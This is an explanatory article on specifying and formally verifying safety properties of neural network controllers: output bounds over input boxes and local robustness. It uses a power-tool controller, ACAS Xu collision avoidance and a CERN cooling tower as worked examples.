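# Specifying safety properties for neural network controllers: output bounds over a whole input region and local robustness around a reference input

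## Neural network controllers and what it means to state a property of one

A controller is the component of a machine that turns measurements into commands. Examples include a thermostat and the software that sets the motor torque in a power tool. Engineers now build some controllers from neural networks, which are functions with thousands of numerical parameters. A training program adjusts these parameters until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes down the rule such a network follows, so nobody can check it by reading it. One alternative is formal verification, in which a person states a desired property of the network mathematically and a program tries to prove that it holds for every input the property covers. The proof covers only that property, so the machine can still be unsafe if the property was badly chosen.

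### A controller in a power tool

An impact wrench tightens bolts with fast rotary blows. A motor turns a spindle, which drives a hammer via steel balls in grooves, and the hammer strikes an anvil up to 40 times a second. *Learning-based Approximate Model Predictive Control for an Impact Wrench Tool* (Benazet, Ricca and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller for such a tool that researchers at ETH Zurich developed with the toolmaker Hilti. Every millisecond, the controller takes in six numbers: the angles and speeds of the hammer and spindle, the target angle for the next blow, and the previous torque command. It outputs a new motor torque, which must lie between −0.5 and 0 newton-metres.

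The physical system under control, here the motor, spindle, spring and hammer, is the plant. Controller and plant together form a closed loop, because each command changes the next measurement. Write x_t for the controller's input at step t, u_t for its command, f for the controller and p for the plant. In simplified form the loop is then

u_t = f(x_t),  x_{t+1} = p(x_t, u_t).

The group wanted to use model predictive control (MPC) for f. At every step, an MPC controller uses a model of the plant to search for the best sequence of commands over a short horizon, here 30 steps, subject to stated limits. It applies the first command and then searches again. The wrench needs a command every millisecond, but on a desktop processor the search took 115.9 milliseconds on average and 326 at worst. Benazet and colleagues therefore solved the search problem in advance for 1.5 million sampled situations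 and trained a network to reproduce the solutions. On the same processor, the network took 0.24 milliseconds on average but 1.64 at worst.

Other groups have also replaced an MPC with a neural network that imitates it. De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues (2026), in *An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation*, swing up and balance a pendulum on a rotating arm. Their MPC averages 114 milliseconds per command and can take 733, while the network takes about 5 on an ordinary processor and 0.4 on a graphics processor. In *The Mini Wheelbot* (2025), a network on board a balancing robot computes a command in under 0.3 milliseconds, while the optimisation it replaces takes several hundred milliseconds on a desktop machine. CERN has a network that approximates an MPC for a cooling tower. According to the survey *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*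 (2025), replacing an MPC this way makes sense when it already controls the plant well and only its computing time is a problem.

Another remedy for slow MPC is to compute the whole control law in advance and store it as a table of regions, each with its own simple formula. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen, 2026) points out that the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of constraints. The computation needed to evaluate a network, by contrast, does not grow with the amount of training data.

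The torque limit is a constraint in the wrench's MPC search, so every solution satisfies it, but a network that only imitates those solutions has no such constraint built in. De Baecke and colleagues make this point about imitation in general and add a safety filter behind their network for that reason. Without such a filter, someone has to establish separately that the network stays within the limits.

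### The network as a function

A feedforward network passes its input through a fixed series of layers, without loops. With m layers and x as the input, it computes

z_0 = x,
z_k = ReLU(W_k z_{k−1} + b_k) for k = 1, …, m − 1,
f(x) = W_m z_{m−1} + b_m.

The matrices W_k and vectors b_k are the network's parameters, which stay fixed after training. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative component with zero, so ReLU(a) = max(a, 0). The graph of a ReLU network is therefore made of flat pieces joined at their edges, and much of the verification literature assumes this structure. The wrench and pendulum networks instead use tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve. This changes which proof methods apply, but properties are stated the same way.

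Two tiny networks in the lecture notes of Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, show how little the weights reveal. One computes the larger of two numbers exactly:

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂).

The other has the same shape and less tidy weights. Call it N:

N(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07.

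N is close to the maximum of its two inputs on the three examples Bollig lists: it outputs 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). But at (−5, −5) all three ReLU terms are zero, and N outputs 0.07 where the maximum is −5. No number of tests on positive inputs would have revealed this error.

### The general form of a property, and why tests cannot establish it

It is often hard to define what a correct network is. As Bollig remarks, anyone who could write down exactly which pictures show a dog would probably not need a network to recognise dogs. Controllers are easier in this respect, since engineers usually know some limits that the commands must respect. Fink, Adiego and colleagues, in *Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, use a general form that covers many such requirements. Fix a set X of inputs and a set Y of allowed outputs, and require that

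for every x in X, f(x) is in Y.

For the wrench, X could be the operating domain, meaning all the inputs the controller has to handle, and Y could be the torques from −0.5 to 0 newton-metres.

The property is hard to establish by testing because it must hold for every input in X, which normally contains infinitely many, and each test checks only one. A single failed test refutes the property, but however many tests pass, some inputs remain untested.

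Sampling can support a weaker, statistical statement. Benazet and colleagues simulated 35,000 runs of the wrench from random starting points, and asked in how many of them the network stayed within 2% of the MPC's output at every step. It did so in 97.99%. A standard inequality then gives 99% confidence that the true rate is at least 97.1%. This is useful to know, and it is a long way from "every". The network left the 2% band in about 700 of the simulated runs, and the confidence statement holds only for starting points drawn at random in the same way as the tests. An operator with an unusual socket on an unusual bolt may start somewhere that the sampling seldom reached. (Leaving the band is also a different matter from breaking a torque limit, which the figure does not measure.)

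### One evaluation, or the whole run

The torque limit concerns a single evaluation of the network: put in six numbers, look at what comes out. Fink and colleagues call such a property static. A temporal property concerns the closed loop over time, typically in the form

for every time t, x_t is in the safe set.

The wrench has one of these too. If the angle between hammer and spindle exceeds 2.11 radians, the hammer hits the end of its groove, and the impact shakes the tool and the user's hand. Whether that happens depends on the sequence of torque commands and on how the spring and hammer respond, so a network could respect the torque limit at every step and still drive the hammer into the end of the groove.

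Proving a temporal property therefore takes a model of the plant as well as the network. Tools often cover only a fixed number of steps, because they have to compute the set of states the plant might have reached at each step from the set at the previous step. Sometimes this step-by-step computation can be avoided. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, show how to prove that a plant settles at its target state using an energy-like function V, which is zero at the target and positive elsewhere. The proof only has to show that, within a region the plant does not leave, V decreases in one step from every state except the target. Because this condition involves only single steps, a tool for static properties can check it once the plant model and V are part of the function being analysed.

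### What a verifier returns

A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that a property holds for every input the property covers or to find an input that breaks it. Its verdict is "proved", "broken" or "undecided". A "broken" verdict comes with a counterexample, a concrete input whose output lies outside Y.

All three can arise for the network N above. Let X be the square in which x₁ and x₂ both run from 0 to 1, and let Y be the interval from 0 to 1. The property is false, and the input (0, 1) is a counterexample. A pocket calculator is enough to check that N(0, 1) = 1.067, which is outside Y.

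If Y is widened to the interval from 0 to 1.2, the property becomes true, because the largest output on the square is 1.148, at (1, 0). A simple way to try to prove this is to bound each ReLU term separately. On the square, the three ReLU values cannot exceed 0.53, 1.13 and 1.03, and putting these into the formula gives an upper bound of 2.15 for the output. This bound is valid but too loose to prove the property, because no single input maximizes all three terms. A verifier that stopped here would have to return "undecided".

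It can also cut the square into quarters and repeat the calculation on each. Two of the quarters have upper bounds of about 1.11, which is low enough to prove the property there. The other two have upper bounds of about 1.60 and need to be cut further. The α,β-CROWN verifier works the same way but computes much tighter bounds, and Li and colleagues report that it can process tens of thousands of such pieces at once on a graphics processor.

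*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as sound if every property it reports as true is true, and complete if it reports every true property as true. The bounding method without cutting is sound but incomplete, as the 2.15 shows. A program that searches for counterexamples and reports "true" whenever it finds none is complete but unsound.

For ReLU networks a method can be both. Bollig proves that an algorithm can decide any property of such a network that can be expressed with linear inequalities, logical connectives and quantifiers. But the time needed can grow exponentially with the network's size, so in practice verifiers run with a time limit and leave some properties undecided.

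Soundness matters more for safety work, because a false proof may put a dangerous controller into service, while an undecided verdict only takes up time. The scoring of the field's annual competition reflects this. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, an undecided verdict earns none, and a wrong verdict loses 150 (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). The organisers check each counterexample by running the network on it.

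Even a sound verifier can prove a property that the running network does not have, because the proof normally assumes exact arithmetic, while the processor rounds. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can come out as 0 or 1 depending on the order of the operations. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit such differences, and every verifier they tested proved false properties of the running network.

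### Distance between inputs

Some properties concern inputs that lie close together, and for these one needs a measure of distance. The usual choice is the maximum norm, which takes the largest difference in any single component:

‖x − x′‖∞ = max over i of |x_i − x′_i|.

The points (0.2, 0.5) and (0.3, 0.1) are 0.4 apart in this norm. The Manhattan distance adds the differences and gives 0.5. The maximum norm suits controllers because it lets every measurement be off by up to ε at the same time, as can happen when each sensor has its own error. It also suits verifiers because the inputs within ε of a point x0 form a box, with the i-th component running from x0_i − ε to x0_i + ε, and the bounding method above can handle and split boxes.

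The choice of norm affects which inputs a proof covers. For a network with n inputs, the Manhattan distance between two points is at least the maximum-norm distance and at most n times as large; Alsmeier and colleagues give the general inequality. A proof for all points within ε of the reference input in the maximum norm therefore also covers all points within ε in the Manhattan distance. The converse does not hold, because with the wrench's six inputs, a point can be within ε in the maximum norm but 6ε away in the Manhattan distance.

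### Two forms of property, and two meanings of "global"

Most properties that engineers state for a single evaluation of a controller take one of two forms. An input-box property requires every input in a box, defined by a lower and an upper limit for each component, to give an output in an allowed set. Local robustness requires every input within a tolerance ε of a reference input x0 to give an output within a tolerance δ of the reference output f(x0). This notation is not standard. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017), for example, uses δ for the size of the input change.

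Papers contrast "global" with "local" in two ways. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) calls a specification global if it applies to the entire input domain, and local if it applies to small regions around known inputs. By that usage, the wrench's torque limit is a global property when X is the whole operating domain. The term "global robustness" is narrower. The 2017 paper and *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) use it for a property that has no fixed reference input and instead compares any two inputs in a region that lie within the input tolerance of each other. Proving a torque limit over the whole operating domain does not prove global robustness, because the limit only requires each output to lie in Y, while global robustness compares the outputs for two inputs.

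## Output bounds over a whole input region

For a controller f with n inputs, write l_i and u_i for the lower and upper limits of the i-th input and Y for the set of allowed outputs. An input-box property is then the requirement that

for every x with l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i (i = 1, …, n), f(x) is in Y.

The wrench's torque limit has this form if its operating domain is a box. A controller can satisfy the limit even if its torque jumps from −0.5 to 0 newton-metres between two almost identical inputs.

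A proof for one input box also covers every smaller box inside it, and a proof for one output set Y also covers every set that contains Y. An engineer can therefore shrink the box or widen Y until the verifier succeeds, but each change weakens the guarantee. The choice of box and Y should be based on the machine and its hazards, not on what a verifier can handle.

### Choosing the box and the allowed outputs

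The widest sensible box contains every reading that the sensors can produce, including those from a broken sensor. But training data rarely cover the whole box, and outside that data a network's output can be badly wrong, as the small network N's was at (−5, −5). A property over such a box tends to hold only if Y allows a wide range of outputs.

The operating domain usually gives a smaller box. For a cooling tower at CERN, discussed below, the three input temperatures range from 20 to 25, 23 to 27 and 8 to 21 degrees, according to Fernández Adiego in *Formal verification of critical PLC programs and neural network controllers at CERN*. A proof over this box does not cover a reading of 30 degrees, so the software needs to check whether the inputs are in range and use a simpler fallback instead of the network when they are not. The check takes only two comparisons per input.

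A box can also describe one hazardous situation, such as two aircraft flying straight at each other, in which engineers know of something the controller must not do.

The limits on the outputs may be fixed, as with the torque, or depend on a mode. For example, a fan may have to run at 60% or more in one mode and stand still in another. Where the network scores several options and the machine takes the best, the property usually compares the scores, such as y₁ > y₂. Linear inequalities, sometimes joined by "or", can express all of these properties. This matters because verifiers mostly work with linear conditions on inputs and outputs, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*.

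### Ten properties for aircraft collision avoidance

The oldest benchmark in the field concerns ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice for each situation in a table of over two gigabytes, a worrying size for certified aircraft hardware. They then explored replacing the table with neural networks and arrived at a set of 45 that together need less than three megabytes. Earlier certification work had run the system through 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation cannot rule out faults at untested inputs. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore checked ten properties of the networks with a new verifier of the same name.

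Each network takes five inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), in feet;
- θ, the direction in which the intruder lies, measured from the own aircraft's heading, in radians;
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's heading, in radians;
- v_own and v_int, the speeds of the two aircraft, in feet per second.

Two further quantities, the previous advisory (five possibilities) and the time τ until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values), determine which of the 45 networks to use. Each network has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in total. It outputs a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", weak left and weak right (1.5 degrees per second), and strong left and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

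Property 1 reads:

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v_own ≥ 1145 and v_int ≤ 60, then the score for clear of conflict is at most 1500.

Property 3 reads:

if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960, then the score for clear of conflict is not the lowest.

Where these boxes have no stated bound, the limits of the networks' input domain apply. Property 7 covers intruders in every direction, with ρ up to 60,760 and both speeds up to 1200.

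Cordeiro and colleagues attribute the properties to the engineers who designed the collision-avoidance software, although they count nine properties and the original Reluplex paper defines ten. The attribution is credible because Guy Katz co-wrote both papers, and two of his Reluplex co-authors, Julian and Kochenderfer, had co-written the 2016 paper that explored replacing the table with a network.

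| No. | Situation | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intruder distant and much slower | Score for clear of conflict at most 1500 | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 |
| 2 | Same box as property 1 | Score for clear of conflict not the highest | Proved for 1, broken for 35 |
| 3 | Intruder straight ahead, approaching | Clear of conflict not advised | Proved for 42 |
| 4 | Intruder straight ahead, flying away more slowly | Clear of conflict not advised | Proved for 42 |
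| 5 | Intruder near, approaching from the left | Strong right | Proved for 1 |
| 6 | Intruder at least 12,000 feet away, not ahead | Clear of conflict | Proved for 1 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation | No strong turn | Undecided for 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation, previous advisory weak left | Clear of conflict or weak left | Broken for 1 |
| 9 | Intruder nearby, previous advisory weak right | Strong left | Proved for 1 |
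| 10 | Intruder at least 36,000 feet away | Clear of conflict | Proved for 1 |

Properties 1 and 2 use the same input box, so the difference in their results comes from Y. Property 1 requires the score for clear of conflict to stay at or below 1500 throughout the box, and property 2 requires that it never be the worst of the five scores. At least 31 networks satisfy property 1 but violate property 2 at some input. Since the system acts on the ranking of the scores, property 1 alone does little to constrain the advice that the aircraft gets.

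The failures of property 2 were acceptable because the property was stricter than it needed to be. The networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, so if that was a turn, they may advise a turn even when the intruder is far away. The counterexample to property 8, however, was an input where the network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues said that retraining would address it.

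Property 3 held on every network tested, but its box is narrow. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, from at most 1,800 feet, so they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn changes the heading by less than three degrees in that time. The proof therefore rules out a clearly wrong advisory, but only when hardly any advisory would still help. Showing that following the advisories prevents collisions would require analyzing the closed loop. The box also leaves out half of the head-on encounters. An intruder flying exactly the opposite way has a heading of π, which is the same as −π, but the condition ψ ≥ 3.10 covers only the headings just to one side of this and omits those from −π to −3.10. A trained network need not be symmetric, so the missing half needs its own proof. Property 6 deals with a similar gap by joining two ranges of θ with "or", which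 amounts to two boxes.

Verification time also depends on the size of the input box. The 2017 prototype took under eight hours to check property 3 on 42 networks. Property 1, which allows every θ and ψ, took 110 hours for the 41 networks the prototype could settle. On property 7, which covers nearly the whole domain, the prototype ran out of time on the only network tested. Katz and colleagues prove that deciding such properties is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on all of them.

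### The cooling tower at CERN

CERN's Large Hadron Collider depends on cooling towers for cold water. Hot water enters a tower at the top and meets air coming from below. The controller chooses between three modes. In ventilation mode, nozzles spray the water and a fan drives air through it. In showering mode, the nozzles run without the fan, and in bypass mode, the water skips the spraying. The controller also sets the fan speed. CERN had a model predictive controller (MPC) for this task, but it needs more memory and computing power than is available on the plant's programmable logic controllers (PLCs), the rugged industrial computers that run much of CERN's equipment.

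The network that imitates the MPC is small, with four hidden layers of eight neurons. It takes the outlet temperature, the supply temperature and the wet-bulb temperature (a measure of how far evaporation can cool the water), and it outputs a score for each mode and a fan speed. Fink and Fernández Adiego (2023) stress in *Functional Safety, Formal methods and Neural Networks at BE-ICS* that the network was a preliminary version and that CERN had not deployed it at the time.

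In 2023, Lopez-Miguel, Fernández Adiego and colleagues, in *Verification of neural networks meets PLC code*, wrote six properties for this network:

1. Mode reachability: for each mode, some input leads to it.
2. Fan-speed reachability: for each of the ranges 0–20%, 20–60%, 60–80% and 80–100%, some input leads to a speed in it.
3. Fan-speed constraint: in ventilation mode, the speed is between 60% and 100%.
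4. Monotonicity: if the mode is ventilation and all three temperatures rise, the mode stays the same.
5. No softmax overflow: softmax, the step that turns the mode scores into positive shares, never produces a negative number. A negative share would mean that some intermediate value had grown too large for its storage format.
6. Robustness: a slight change in the inputs does not change the mode.

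They compared three tools. The first, nnenum, is a dedicated verifier for ReLU networks. Z3 is a general-purpose solver for logical formulas. PLCverif, developed at CERN, translates the PLC program itself into a form that a software checker, here CBMC, can analyse. The table gives run times in seconds, with a mean and standard deviation where a property consists of several checks. A dash means the tool could not check the property.

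| Property | Counterexample found | nnenum | Z3 | PLCverif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mode reachability | yes | < 1 | 454 ± 88 | 4932 ± 5908 |
| Fan-speed reachability | yes | < 1 | 1741 ± 1588 | 6162 ± 5909 |
| Fan-speed constraint | yes | – | 1049 | 2469 |
| Monotonicity | yes | < 1 | 727 | 144 |
| No softmax overflow | no | – | – | 11 |
| Robustness | yes | – | 2820 | 3517 |

Five of the six rows have a counterexample, but only two of these, for the fan-speed constraint and monotonicity, point to likely defects. For the reachability properties, a counterexample is the desired result. Fink and colleagues explain that to show a speed range is reachable, one claims that every input in the domain gives a speed outside the range and lets the verifier refute the claim. For robustness, counterexamples are unavoidable if the network can choose more than one mode, because two very similar inputs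 on either side of a border between modes get different modes. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues wanted to use these counterexamples to show engineers where the borders lie.

The dedicated verifier was thousands of times faster than the other tools on most of what it could check, but it could not check much. It cannot handle softmax, so the group left that step out. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so omitting it does not affect questions about the chosen mode, but it prevents the verifier from detecting an overflow in softmax. The verifier also accepts only one output, so the group had to split the network into a mode part and a speed part, and could not check the fan-speed constraint, which involves both. PLCverif could express all six properties and worked on the program that would run on the PLC.

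This advantage is hard to exploit on larger networks. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight software verifiers on neural network code, and the results were disappointing.

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues also checked all six properties by plain testing, running the network on every combination of inputs in steps of a tenth of a degree. The three inputs have 51, 41 and 131 possible values, which makes 273,921 combinations, and checking all the properties at once took 288 seconds. PLCverif searched the same finite set, because its temperatures were also in tenths, and took 2,469 seconds for the fan-speed constraint alone.

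Unlike most testing, this check covers every input in the region, provided that the running controller also receives its temperatures in tenths of a degree. If the readings are finer, an input such as 20.05 degrees remains untested. Testing in hundredths of a degree would involve 261 million combinations and take over three days at the same speed. Each additional input variable would multiply the number of combinations again.

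### What the printed assertions require

A tool checks an assertion as written, which may differ from what the engineers meant. Nearly all the assertions in the cooling-tower paper have the form "NOT (something bad)", but the one for the fan-speed constraint lacks the NOT. Taken literally, it requires the controller to always be in ventilation mode and run the fan at a forbidden speed. Any input that leads to another mode breaks this assertion, so a counterexample would not show whether the controller obeys the fan-speed constraint.

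A misprint is the most likely explanation. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues replayed a counterexample to this property in a simulator from Siemens, the maker of the PLC, and report that the problem was real. They credit nnenum with finding it, although their table lists the property as one nnenum could not check. The C code that CBMC executed, rather than the printed line, determines what the tool checked. That code is in a public archive, *Verification of a neural network controller encoded on a PLC program* (2023).

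The listing has other inconsistencies. Ventilation is mode 0 in the fan-speed assertion but mode 2 in the monotonicity assertion. The reachability checks give speeds in per cent, with limits such as 20, while the constraint uses 0.6 and 1. If the network outputs a fraction, any sensible speed satisfies "between 0 and 20". None of this would trigger an error message, because each line is a valid assertion, though not always about the intended property.

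The written description of monotonicity is broader than its formula. The description covers any input in ventilation mode and any warmer input, while the printed assertion is an input-box property that only requires ventilation whenever the three temperatures exceed 23.6, 23.0 and 14.1 degrees. *Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (Sommart and Fernández Adiego, 2023) contains a query for the same box, with upper limits of 25, 27 and 21 degrees. The assertion therefore covers temperature rises from a single starting point. If the network chooses ventilation at that point, a counterexample also refutes the general description, but a proof would not have shown that the description holds for other starting points. In Fernández Adiego's slides, monotonicity instead means that the fan does not slow down when the temperature rises.

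### Limits that clipping can enforce

Proving fixed limits on a command can look like wasted effort, because a line of code can enforce them. Karg and Lucia (2020), in *Stability and feasibility of neural network-based controllers via output range analysis*, show that two extra hidden layers in the network can do the same. If ũ is the original output and the limits are u_lb and u_ub, the extended network computes

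s(ũ) = ReLU(u_ub − u_lb − ReLU(u_ub − ũ)) + u_lb.

With the wrench's limits of −0.5 and 0, this becomes ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(−ũ)) − 0.5. An output of −0.3 stays unchanged, 0.2 becomes 0, and −0.8 becomes −0.5. The limits now hold for every input, even outside the operating domain, and outputs already within them do not change.

When each command has its own fixed limit, clipping the output enforces the limits, so there is no need to verify them. Clipping is less straightforward when a limit applies to several commands combined. Suppose two motors may draw 10 amperes each but only 15 between them, and the network requests 10 for both. There are many ways to remove the excess 5 amperes, and the best one depends on what the machine is doing.

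Karg and Lucia's output range analysis can check such joint limits. For each linear constraint on the commands, an optimisation program finds the largest value of the constrained quantity over the input region. A binary variable represents whether each ReLU is active, so the rest of the network can be written as linear constraints. If the largest value is within the limit, the constraint holds for the whole region, and the difference between that value and the limit is the safety margin.

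A proof starts to be worth the effort when the allowed output depends on the situation, though not in every such case. The cooling tower's fan-speed constraint depends on the mode, but one line of PLC code could enforce the constraint by raising the speed to 60% whenever the mode is ventilation. This works because the nearest allowed speed is an obvious substitute for a disallowed one.

ACAS Xu's property 3 has no such substitute. If a network advised "clear of conflict" with an intruder straight ahead, the software could block that advisory, but it would then have to choose one of four turns. The property does not specify which, and making that choice is what the network was trained to do. In such cases it is better to check before deployment that the network never gives the forbidden advisory, and to retrain it if it does.

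### Inputs that cannot occur

A box allows its inputs to vary independently, which physical quantities rarely do. The box for ACAS Xu's property 7 starts at a distance of zero, where one aircraft is directly above the other. The direction θ has no meaning there, but the box contains every θ from −π to π at that distance. For a cooling tower, a box over supply and outlet temperatures can contain points where the tower heats the water.

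Cordeiro and colleagues argue that a specification should leave out inputs that never occur in operation, because there is no reason to require any particular behaviour on them. If the specification includes them, a proof that the property holds for the whole box still covers the possible inputs in it. But if the proof fails, the verifier may return a counterexample that the plant could never produce, and the engineers may then retrain a network that had nothing wrong with it.

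If the relation between the inputs is linear, an extra inequality such as "outlet temperature ≤ supply temperature" removes the impossible combinations. Many verifiers accept the resulting region even though it is no longer a box. Karg and Lucia, for example, use a polygon of positions and velocities instead of a rectangle. If the relation is curved, one can divide the box into many small boxes and discard those that contain only impossible inputs.

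Constraints that exclude impossible inputs must allow for sensor error, because the network receives measurements and not the true state of the plant. If each of two thermometers can be off by half a degree, the outlet reading can exceed the supply reading by a full degree even though the tower never heats the water. The inequality should then be "outlet reading ≤ supply reading + 1". Without the extra degree, the proof would not cover some inputs that the controller will encounter when sensor errors are largest.

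### Camera images

When a controller's inputs are a few physical measurements, physics usually gives a fair idea of which combinations occur. Nobody has a precise definition of which images occur, and boxes describe them badly. Even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs, and almost all the images in the box where every pixel ranges from 0 to 1 are noise. A specification can require the steering angle to stay within fixed limits on this box, but clipping the network's output already ensures that.

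A property about a situation, such as "steer left when the road bends left", needs a region that contains only pictures of left bends. Suppose every pixel is above 0.6 in one such picture, taken in bright sunlight, and below 0.3 in another, taken at dusk. Any box containing both also contains every picture whose pixels lie between 0.3 and 0.6, including a low-contrast picture of a right bend. A network that satisfied the property on this box would steer left at that right bend.

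Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, move the region out of pixel space. They collect front-camera images and the matching control actions from a driving simulator and train an autoencoder on the images. An autoencoder is a pair of networks: an encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers z, and a decoder D reconstructs the image from z. They then divide the space of these short lists into regions bounded by flat faces, one for each kind of control action. Finally, they attach the decoder to the front of the controller f. For a left turn, the property becomes

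for every z in the left-turn region, f(D(z)) is a left-turn command.

The verifier α,β-CROWN can process this combined network, which has far fewer inputs than the image has pixels. To cover changes in brightness, rotation, shifts and motion blur, Parameshwaran and Wang retrain the autoencoder on images altered in these ways.

The proof now concerns meaningful images, but it depends on a second trained network, the decoder. It covers only the images that the decoder produces from the chosen region, so it excludes any camera image that the decoder cannot reproduce, perhaps because the image shows something absent from the simulator. The boundaries of the region also come from labelled data, so a mistake in that data changes the property without anyone editing it.

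According to Cordeiro and colleagues, the more common approach is to approximate the set of realistic inputs by small regions around the training examples. Every picture in a small enough box around a picture of a left bend still shows a left bend, so it is reasonable to require the controller's output to stay close to its output for the original picture.

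## Closeness of outputs around a reference input

Local robustness is a requirement on a small region around one known input. Choose a reference input x0, an input tolerance ε, a reference output r and an output tolerance δ. The property requires that

for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, ‖f(x) − r‖ ≤ δ.

Engineers want local robustness because sensors are noisy. If the wrench's network outputs −0.3 newton-metres for one set of measurements, a slightly different reading of the same situation should not produce −0.1. Both outputs are within the torque limit, but local robustness with r = −0.3 and δ = 0.02 rules out the second. Suitable values of ε and δ depend on the sensors and the plant.

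### Three possible reference outputs

The reference output r can be

- the network's own output at x0, which is f(x0);
- the correct output for x0, which someone has to supply;
- the output at x0 of the controller that the network imitates, such as an MPC.

With r = f(x0), the property does not depend on whether f(x0) is a good output. For example, the small network N is meant to compute the larger of two numbers. Around x0 = (−5, −4), all three of its ReLU terms are zero, so N outputs exactly 0.07 for every input within 0.4 of x0. Local robustness therefore holds there for ε = 0.4, even with δ = 0. But the correct output at x0 is −4, and with r = −4 the property holds only if δ is at least 4.07.

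If the correct output y is known, one can convert between the two versions. Let e = ‖f(x0) − y‖ be the error at x0. If the outputs in the region stay within δ of f(x0), they stay within δ + e of y. Conversely, if they stay within δ of y, they stay within 2δ of f(x0), because f(x0) is also within δ of y. Computing e takes a single evaluation of the network, so it is practical to prove robustness around f(x0) and check the error separately. One can then tell whether a failure comes from a lack of robustness or from the error at x0.

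In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) recommend the same separation of robustness from accuracy during training. A robustness penalty based on the correct output also penalises a network whose outputs are steady but wrong.

Many controllers have no single correct output because several torques would work, so the obvious reference is the command of the controller being imitated. Benazet and colleagues used this reference to test whether the wrench network stayed within 2% of the MPC, but they tested only the inputs that came up in simulation, not a region around each. Agreement with the MPC shows that the network imitates it faithfully, which is useful only to the extent that the MPC itself is good. The reference can also be ambiguous. A PID controller, the standard feedback rule in industry, adds up past errors, so it can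 give different commands for the same current measurements.

A fixed r is also a problem because the right command may change within the region. If the MPC's command changes by 0.05 newton-metres within ε of x0, a network that imitates it perfectly violates the property for any δ below 0.05. The alternative is to compare the two controllers at the same x, which Cordeiro and colleagues call local equivalence when both are networks. If one is an MPC, the verifier would also have to handle its optimisation.

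### "Stability" and "robustness" in aviation and ISO documents

In March 2024 EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. It defines the stability of a model by

‖x′ − x‖ < δ ⇒ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ < ε.

The definition uses δ for the input and ε for the output, the reverse of the usage here. It compares two outputs of the same network, so a network can be stable even when its outputs are wrong. As printed, it also has no fixed reference input, since x and x′ can be any two inputs in the domain.

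EASA defines robustness as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under all foreseeable conditions. Judging performance requires some knowledge of what the output should have been. Under Objective LM-12, a company seeking approval should verify stability over the whole operating domain, against expected disturbances such as sensor noise. Under Objective LM-13, it should verify robustness in adverse conditions, including snow and fog for a camera, inputs unlike the training data, and inputs chosen to cause errors. EASA considers formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations so far. The concept paper is guidance, and EASA has since proposed detailed specifications on trustworthy AI.

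The International Organization for Standardization makes a similar distinction in ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023), the second part of *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*. Stability is the extent to which the output remains the same when the inputs change, while robustness again concerns the level of performance. However, the standard's test for stability requires knowing the expected output in advance, which brings it closer to using the correct output as r. The standard recommends this test for networks that make decisions. For continuous outputs, it considers a "sensitivity" criterion especially suitable. This criterion sets a threshold on how much the output may vary, which corresponds to δ.

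A draft of the third part, ISO (2025), defines stability as the ability to produce invariant output under specified perturbations. Under a literal reading of this definition, a continuous command would almost never be stable. ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard in preparation, uses "stability" to mean local robustness, according to *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm for a Spatial Use Case* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025).

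Control engineers use "stability" in another sense, usually to describe the closed loop, for example when a plant settles at its target state. A network that always outputs the same torque is perfectly stable in EASA's sense, even if the plant never settles.

### Controllers that choose between actions

Some controllers output a choice, such as one of the five ACAS Xu advisories. The natural condition is then that

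for every x with ‖x − x0‖ ≤ ε, the network chooses the same action at x as at x0.

This version has no δ. As before, the correct action or an imitated controller's action can replace the action at x0.

In MathWorks' *Verify Local Robustness of ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, the intruder is 15,000 feet away, directly to the left, and the network advises a weak right turn. MathWorks varies the two speeds and fixes the other three inputs. For variations of up to 3%, the verifier proves that the advice stays the same. For variations of up to 8%, its default method returns "unproven", but either using a tighter method or splitting the intruder's speed range in two completes the proof.

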